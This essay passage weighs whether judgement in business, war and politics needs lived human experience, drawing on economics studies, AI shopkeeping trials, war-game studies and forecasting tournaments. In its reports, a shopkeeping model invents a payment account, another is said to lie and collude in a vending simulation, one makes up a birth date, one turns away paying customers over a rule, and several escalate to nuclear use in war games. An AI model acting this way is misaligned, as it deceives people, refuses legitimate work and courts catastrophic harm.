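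Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, found a similar pattern in 57 years of survey data on the inflation that Americans expected. In simplified form, their estimates imply that a person who meets unexpected inflation revises her forecast by

(3 / age) × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect 3 percent inflation and it turns out to be 9, the 30-year-old raises her forecast by 0.6 points and the 60-year-old by 0.3. Younger people react more because each new year is a larger share of their lives so far.

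Expertise does not remove the effect. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) applied a rule of this kind to everyone who had served since 1951 on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve. They used the inflation in each member's lifetime to calculate the forecast that experience alone would suggest. These forecasts helped predict how members voted, how much their speeches stressed the danger of inflation, and how their official projections differed. An earlier draft, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2016), covers votes from March 1951 to January 2014. The chance of a dissenting vote for tighter policy rose by about a third if a member's experience-based forecast was one standard deviation higher than those of colleagues at the same meeting.

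Henry Wallich, who lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child, dissented 27 times as a Federal Reserve governor between 1974 and 1986, nearly always because he wanted tighter monetary policy. Inflation was high for much of that time, so his childhood may have taught him something his colleagues had missed.

On the whole, though, the effect looks more like members giving their own past too much weight than like insight. Everyone on the committee could read the same inflation record, and a member's year of birth is no evidence about next year's prices. If the economy has changed, recent years may deserve extra weight, but that applies to members of every age. Wallich's past was useful because the 1970s happened to resemble it. The same habit would have misled a member who grew up when prices were falling.

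Members who have suffered from inflation may also give its harm more weight, so two members with the same forecast could reasonably vote differently. But the members' forecasts also varied with their experience, so different values cannot fully explain their votes.

*Description and experience* (2016) separated the effect of experience from that of information more cleanly. Investors in a simulated market based on the Spanish stock index learned about a crash either by living through it, one period at a time, or by studying graphs. Those who had lived through it took less risk afterwards. When the researchers replaced the crash with a boom, those who had lived through it took more risk than those who had seen graphs. Experience changed how they behaved without giving them any extra facts about the market.

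Malmendier argues that experiences have lasting effects because they strengthen some connections in the brain and weaken others. This may explain why people's experiences still influence their forecasts after they have read the statistics, but that influence does not make the forecasts more accurate.

An outsider can account for these effects without experiencing them. Malmendier and her colleagues predicted votes from birth years and inflation data, which any computer can use. Such predictions matter to a central bank because the public has to believe its promises. In ScienceBlog's *Experience informs inflation expectations*, Nagel says that the public needs to live with low and stable inflation for a while before believing in it. Whoever drafts the next promise of price stability should therefore look up what inflation different generations have lived through.

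### Rare events

A person lives through few financial crises in one lifetime, and small samples are a poor guide to rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared students who read the odds of a gamble with students who had to discover them by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2. The certain loss was chosen by 64 percent of the students who read the odds and 28 percent of those who learned from experience.

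Sampling explains part of the difference. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times for each option. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, chance of never seeing the large loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such bad luck accounted for the result, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even apart from sampling error. In a related task, people repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They were told the odds and at first tended to choose the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds with feedback most preferred the gamble.

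The students and the people in *Depression Babies* both leaned heavily on the few events they had seen. The Depression generation had lived through a rare disaster and seem to worry too much about another. Most of the students met the rare disaster seldom or not at all, so they worried less. Bankers may likewise be too confident if their careers began after the last panic, or too cautious if it ruined them.

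Bankers who have lived through few bank failures can underestimate how common they are, and the usual remedy is to read written records. A language model has read about far more failures than any banker has lived through, but it may overestimate how common they are, because people write more about crashes than about quiet years. A count of how many banks failed in each decade would correct either mistake.

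### An AI shopkeeper

Experience can mislead people, but that does not show that a system without it can run a business. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, carried the goods. Claudius quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk and refused to order dangerous items, but it lost money.

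Anthropic blamed many of the failures on weak tools and poor memory, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it agree too readily to customers' requests. The table lists mistakes from the first trial and a longer second phase, with a judgement on whether human experience would have prevented each one.

| Failure | Likely cause | Would human experience have helped? |
|---|---|---|
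| Passing up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online | Poor judgement | Hardly, since subtraction shows the profit |
| Telling customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Invented information | No |
| Selling tungsten cubes for less than they cost | No research before quoting a price | No |
| Bringing back discounts days after announcing their end | Eagerness to please, poor memory | Perhaps, if losing money had hurt |
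| Believing, without evidence, that staff had elected a new chief executive | Gullibility | Probably, since most adults have met people who lie |
| Agreeing to a type of contract on onion prices that a 1958 US law bans | No legal check | No, since few shopkeepers know the law |
| Offering a guard $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | No legal check | Somewhat, since most workers there know roughly what the minimum is |

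The model's gullibility is the evidence that best supports the argument that mastering economics requires human experience. A shopkeeper who has lost money to a charming customer does not need a rule to be wary of the next one. But the model's training data included many accounts of fraud, and its training to be agreeable made it less likely to apply what it could have learned from them.

Claudius at one point acted as if it had a body, telling customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, a cartoon family. Anthropic does not know what set this off. The model learned from text written by people with bodies, in which shopkeepers make deliveries, so it may simply have continued in that role. Its mistake about what it was does not explain the shop's losses, which came mostly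 from bad prices.

The second phase used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic compared such procedures to institutional memory. People often write a checklist after losing money, and Claudius could benefit from their experience without having gone through it.

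Anthropic made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, and people still had to get the agents out of some bad deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tried the system in their newsroom talked the machine into giving away its whole stock.

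Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses. This suggests that human experience has an advantage because it differs from person to person. A rate-setting committee whose members grew up in different decades has some protection against being swayed by any one member's past, which a committee of identical models lacks.

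### Simulated profits and real losses

Later models do far better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs found that the best models kept working steadily all year and got good prices by haggling or finding other suppliers.

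AI models are not always too nice in business. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded in Andon Labs' simulation. Agents in *Vending-Bench 2* receive instructions that only their final bank balance counts. Claudius gave things away and Opus 5 cheated, but both lacked human experience, so that lack alone cannot explain either fault. Training and instructions are more likely causes.

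Agents did worse in a harder simulation, where they managed prices, marketing and budgets for a fictional company that started with $1 million. Only three models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ended with more than that, and a program that followed fixed rules beat all of them. The program had no human experience either, although the people who wrote its rules did. The models evidently failed to find a good policy that someone could write down.

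Real shops are less predictable. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna interviewed and hired staff, but made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of the attendance policy it had written. A better system of notes might have prevented this memory failure. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to Slashdot, though many new shops with human managers also lose money.

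Andon Labs then tested whether models could invent businesses as well as run them. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and had to deliver its products within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

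| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 sold reports for building permits and funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4 percent for typical businesses run by people. The gap could mean that the model misjudged what customers wanted, or only that strangers hesitate to buy from a three-day-old website. A comparison with people starting businesses under the same conditions would have been much more useful.

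Some obstacles had nothing to do with judging a market. AI systems have no date of birth to enter on sign-up forms. Fable refused to invent one, while Neon twice made one up. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which raises the question of who may sign a contract.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid human freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best success rate at the index's release was 2.5 percent, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent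 for Fable 5.2 when run at high effort.

The best rate therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although no model gained a human body or lived a human life in that time. This makes the lack of a human life a poor explanation for the 97.5 percent failure rate in 2025, since so many of those failures disappeared without one. Better models and better software around them are the obvious explanation for the improvement. Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the score alone does not show why.

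The index also leaves out much of what a business owner does. A freelancer's client has already decided what is worth making and described it in a brief. Fable 5.2 had no brief when it started its five businesses, and had to find out what strangers would pay for by making them offers. Hayek thought that only individuals know how much their ends matter to them. If he was right, any newcomer has to learn this from what people buy, and Fable 5.2 had very little to learn from in 77 hours and 11 sales.

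## War: danger, uncertainty and command

In war, a wrong guess can kill the person who makes it. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who first went to war as a boy, argued in his posthumous *On War* (1832) that nobody can see where war's difficulties lie without "personal knowledge of War". If he was right, a system that has only read about war lacks something a commander needs.

### A resistant medium

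"Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," Clausewitz wrote, and he called the cause of the difficulty friction. His example was a traveller who expects to finish a journey in a few hours, then meets bad roads, a dark night and no fresh horses, and is glad to reach any lodging. In an army, any of thousands of people can cause such a delay.

Danger, physical exertion and unreliable information add to the friction and make war what Clausewitz called "a resistant medium", like water to someone trying to walk through it. Danger affects people's feelings as well as their understanding, and frightened people tend to believe the worst reports. The only remedy Clausewitz knew was for an army to get used to war.

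Fear and exhaustion do not impair a program's judgement, because it feels neither, but the soldiers who carry out its plan feel both. The program would have to allow for this by using armies' records of how far tired troops can march. It would also face friction of its own, because sensors fail and enemies jam radio links and send false data.

Clausewitz thought that soldiers could pass on some of their experience. He advised states that had long been at peace to recruit foreign officers who had recently fought. These officers would have taught their new colleagues mainly through daily contact. This fits Collins's view of expertise better than the view that each person must have been in battle.

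A commander also needs what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil* (French for "glance"), the ability to quickly recognize a truth that others would miss or reach only after long reflection. Nothing in this definition refers to a body. Programs already make fast judgements of this kind in the game StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map. However, a program can practise the game millions of times under fixed rules, which is impossible in war.

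### Where a battle stops

Clausewitz described fighting as a trial of moral and physical forces by means of the physical ones. He used "moral forces" to mean courage, confidence and will. He thought the purpose of war was to make opponents do what one wants. Even if their army is destroyed and their country occupied, the war goes on until their government signs a peace or their people submit.

Like a tank's need for fuel, the range of a gun and the distance at which radar detects an aircraft do not depend on what anyone believes. Surrender and deterrence do. A simple model shows how the two kinds of fact combine. Suppose that 100 tanks meet 80 equally good ones on open ground, where every tank can fire at every enemy tank. According to equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, the difference between the squares of the two forces stays constant:

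A² − B² = 100² − 80² = 3,600

If the smaller force fights to its last tank, the larger one has √3,600 = 60 tanks left. If the smaller force withdraws after losing 20 tanks, with 60 left, the larger one has √(3,600 + 60²), or about 85. The physical facts determine how the two sides' losses are related, but the crews' will to fight determines when the battle stops.

Predicting that moment requires estimating what the crews believe about their chances and each other, as with depositors in a bank run. Experienced people can get this badly wrong. In February 2022, American officials warned that Kyiv could fall to Russia within days. They could count Russian tanks accurately but underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight.

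### Commanders and leaders without combat experience

Dwight Eisenhower had never been in combat when he took command of the Allied invasion of North Africa in 1942. He had spent the First World War training tank crews in the United States. In 1944 he commanded the Normandy landings, which he postponed by a day because of the weather and then ordered when his meteorologist predicted a short break in the storm. He based that decision on reports and advice, and he still had no combat experience of his own.

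His career is a good counterexample to the claim that a commander must have fought. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because he had served in the army for more than 25 years and knew what soldiers were like. Some of his senior subordinates had the combat experience he lacked, including Bernard Montgomery, whom a sniper had shot through the lung in 1914. One famous success also cannot show how well commanders without combat experience usually do.

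Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), they report that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start military disputes and wars. Horowitz suggests in the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’* that those who had served without seeing combat had enjoyed the benefits of military life "without facing the risk of death", and gives Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples.

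A language model trained on military writing may resemble these leaders in having a lot of information about force and no experience of danger. Inexperience of danger cannot explain the pattern by itself, however, because leaders who had never served had not faced death in battle either, and they were less likely to start conflicts. The authors also warn on the Cambridge Blog that such experiences do not predict behaviour perfectly. Eisenhower, for example, accepted an armistice in Korea six months after becoming president.

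How often leaders start conflicts does not measure their skill. A leader may show skill by starting a war that achieves its aims with few losses, or make a mistake by avoiding a war that would have stopped a worse one. To measure skill, researchers would have to compare what leaders achieved with what they could have achieved, given their armies, allies and enemies. Countries under threat may also choose different kinds of leaders than countries at peace do, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a leader's past from those of the situation.

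### Cicero and abstract games

Machines have had some success in games that combine fighting with negotiation. In Diplomacy, which is set before the First World War, seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies whom they may later betray. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which played 40 games against people in an online league and scored more than twice their average. Cicero used a language model to write its messages and a separate system to plan. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the planning system supplied the core of Cicero's strategy.

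Later research suggests that Cicero won more through tactics than through negotiation. In "More Victories, Less Cooperation" (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but had trouble with deception and persuasion. In "Democratizing Diplomacy" (2025), Alexander Duffy and colleagues describe software they built that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training.

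Machines can also lose at games where human experience should hardly matter. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held tournaments with more than 200 people and found that the human players outperformed language models. The game involves no danger, morale or local custom, so the models must have lost for another reason, such as weaker reasoning about what opponents would do.

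### The first war games with language models

Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant tendency to de-escalate later.

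Nuclear attacks were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the peaceful scenario, they made up 7 percent of its actions, compared with about 0.2 percent for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and none for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. The explanation it generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 had no more experience of danger than GPT-4-Base, so training must account for most of the difference.

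These simulations had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, they had to respond after a new American weapon misfired and caused casualties among a Chinese maritime militia. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

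GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways. All three were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when asked directly for a team's decision, and closer to the experts when they simulated a discussion first. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the simulated discussions got longer.

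The simulated discussions were poor, though, because the imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. This is a more serious failing than a general bias towards force, because commanders have to predict how particular opponents will behave. The three models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

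### Nuclear crises in 2026

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models lead two rival nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

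Payne ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model used them and how its results changed when the scenario set a deadline. The wins exclude games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
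|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 made lesser nuclear moves that the simulation's random accidents then escalated. The models reasoned a good deal about each other's credibility. Claude did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further once the fighting became serious.

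No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, however badly it was losing. Real leaders have made concessions, as John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

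A much larger test produced less alarming figures. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. Such inconsistency would make a model hard to rely on for advice, whatever it recommended on average.

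The gap between 2 percent and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of at least one such decision in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent. To reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. Payne's models were therefore readier to use nuclear weapons, but not nearly fifty times readier.

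### Fear, rules or training

Payne suggests that the models may have lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Another researcher, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), thinks they may not understand stakes as people do. Either could be part of the explanation. But no model felt fear in any of these experiments, so something else must explain why GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

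The rules of Payne's game are one possible explanation for the models' escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that stepped back would lose ground unless its opponent also stepped back. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but deaths were not part of the victory conditions. A human player trying to win under these rules would also have had a reason to escalate.

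*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this idea. The AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

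Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. Nuclear strategists have written much about threats and resolve, but little about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. If Panda and Reddie are right, the lack of records of those private doubts limits the models more than the lack of a body does. Historians could supply some of these records from declassified minutes.

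The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without retaliation. In one scenario the country was already winning, so it had no need to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 93 percent of 30 runs when told to reason in English, and in 37 percent when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral cost and millions of lives, although the prompt did not.

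Touchent suggests that Japanese texts carry the memory of the atomic bombings. That may be true, but no model mentioned Hiroshima, and in the main experiment French prompts also stopped Sonnet from launching in this scenario. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Still, Sonnet had no more fear of death in Japanese than in English, so its restraint must have come from what it had learned from text. This is evidence that writing can convey some of the horror of nuclear war.

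A defender of premise 3 could reply that restraint is worth little if it depends on the language of the prompt, and that people who have experienced danger do not need to be reminded that mass killing is wrong. The first point is good, but the second gives people too much credit, at least when they answer hypothetical questions. In "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported that a majority of Americans surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers, even though the respondents all had bodies and could imagine dying.

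### What a war game leaves out

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play under the same conditions, so their results cannot show that the models were more warlike than humans would have been. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues that such experiments cannot replace historical analysis or studies of human subjects. Comparing the models with history is also difficult, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and leaders in past crises did not earn points for escalating.

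Adding human players would help, but it would not put anyone in danger. The 214 experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study knew that no sailor would drown because of their advice. League and Dawson note that war games give human players a stronger bias towards action than real crises do. But Rivera and colleagues cite John Emery's research on earlier war games, in which heavy use of computers was associated with more use of nuclear weapons. Emery thought that realistic games made people "feel the weight of decision-making". If so, people can bring some of their fear and sympathy into a game.

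Researchers could test whether combat experience adds anything by giving the same crisis, in a tabletop war game, to combat veterans, officers who have never fought, civilians and language models. They would need to judge players on whether they achieved their country's aims and with what losses, rather than on how often they attacked. If the veterans did no better than the officers who had never fought, Clausewitz's claim about personal knowledge of war would look weaker for the people who plan wars. It might still be true of those who lead soldiers under fire, since a tabletop game can't test that.

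## Politics: judgement, forecasting and persuasion

Most politicians never see combat, but people credit the best of them with a feel for situations that nobody can learn from books. In *Political Judgement*, a 1957 talk for BBC radio, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called it a sense of "what fits with what, what springs from what, what leads to what" in a particular situation.

Berlin thought that no science could replace this sense. Hörcher explains in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history* (2026) that Berlin held that politics has no general laws like those of nature, because people choose freely and each nation has its own political culture. A general law covers what many situations have in common, but a statesman also has to deal with what is peculiar to his own situation. *Political Science and Political Understanding* (2004) argues that Berlin meant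 political judgement as an alternative to a science of politics.

Maclean's *Political scientists IV* quotes Berlin as finding this understanding in Bismarck, Talleyrand and Franklin Roosevelt, and also in the great psychological novelists, but not in Newton, Einstein or Freud. The novelists help the case for machines, since they put their understanding of people into text. Berlin also described the statesman's data as too numerous, too fast and too mixed together for anyone to label, but this need not stop language models, which learn from unlabelled data. However, he thought a statesman had an "almost sensuous" contact with the data. A system that reads the transcript of a speech lacks the contact a party leader has when she watches her colleagues' faces during it.

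Like Aristotle and Oakeshott, Berlin relied on examples. In the printed version of the talk, Berlin (1996) started from common criticisms of statesmen, such as that they do not understand their times. But people usually make these criticisms after a statesman has failed, and whether a gamble makes a leader look wise or blind depends on how it turns out. Separating judgement from luck requires recording many predictions in advance and counting how many come true.

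### Experts, amateurs and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied expert forecasts for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a party's share of seats rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each one a probability.

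On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and no better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news. Students who had read only a short briefing did worse, so some knowledge helped.

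Tetlock borrowed a distinction from another of Berlin's essays, between the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, and the fox, who knows many things. Experts who explained everything with one big theory made less accurate forecasts than those who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions. This supports Berlin's distrust of theory. But statistical models were more accurate than even the foxes, which Berlin would not have expected.

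A defender of Berlin could fairly object that Tetlock tested commentators, while Berlin was writing about statesmen, who have inside knowledge and can influence events. But the statesmen's judgement would still be untested.

In 2011 a US intelligence research agency started a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a team of several thousand volunteers who answered questions such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them into teams. One was a retired Department of Agriculture employee. About an hour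 of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10 percent.

Researchers disagree about how far these amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the superforecasters had done about 30 percent better than analysts who could read secret material. In "Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts" (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued that much of this gap came from how each group's forecasts were combined. The project used its best formula to combine the amateurs' forecasts, while the analysts' were combined through an internal prediction market with little trading. When the amateurs also used a market, the two groups did about equally well. The amateurs may not have been better judges, but the analysts gained no clear advantage from their experience and access to secret material.

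A company that grew out of the project still employs superforecasters. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), it scored their forecasts for 16 races with the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Ohio an 85 percent chance. When the Democrat won, this added (0.85 − 1)², or about 0.02, while the 74 percent on the prediction market Polymarket added about 0.07. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. But the superforecasters' clearest gains came from greater confidence in Democrats, who did well across the country, so this may be one good guess more than 16.

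A statistical model did well in the same elections. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that his team's model gave Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House, compared with 94.5 percent on Polymarket. The Democrats won, but one result is very little evidence of which figure was better. More usefully, he reports that the model's forecasts for individual seats were better calibrated than the average for other models and expert raters.

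### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

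Their reason was that chance plays a large part in both activities. No forecaster can remove the resulting error, and they thought skilled people were already close to the best possible performance. This limit would apply to both people and machines, as do the limits that chaos places on forecasting, so it does not support premise 3.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argued that both predictions were already false or soon would be. The best evidence on the first comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that has run tournaments between AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked both sides the same 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions,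 into another.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the humans gave to it. The table shows the average scores for all types of question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists for each season in which the two sides met.

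| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 70 percent probability to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8 percent. The difference in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

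In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville says he thinks language models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not. He works with a company that makes one of the leading bots, but the tournament results support his view.

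The leading bots add other steps to a language model. The top bot in the spring tournament, for example, ran several news searches in parallel and combined forecasts from more than one run of its models. Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which get a news summary and a short prompt. The prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, a rule that would have helped many of Tetlock's experts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of these simple bots ranked 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, against 1,130 people.

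On a strict reading, the first prediction has survived so far. Bots have caught up with a team of professionals but have not clearly passed it, and winning a contest among hundreds of individuals also takes luck. The results still count against premise 3, because the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year without living a human life. They relied on reporters who had spoken to officials and watched events, but a human forecaster who never leaves her desk relies on the same reporters, and nobody concludes from this that she lacks judgement.

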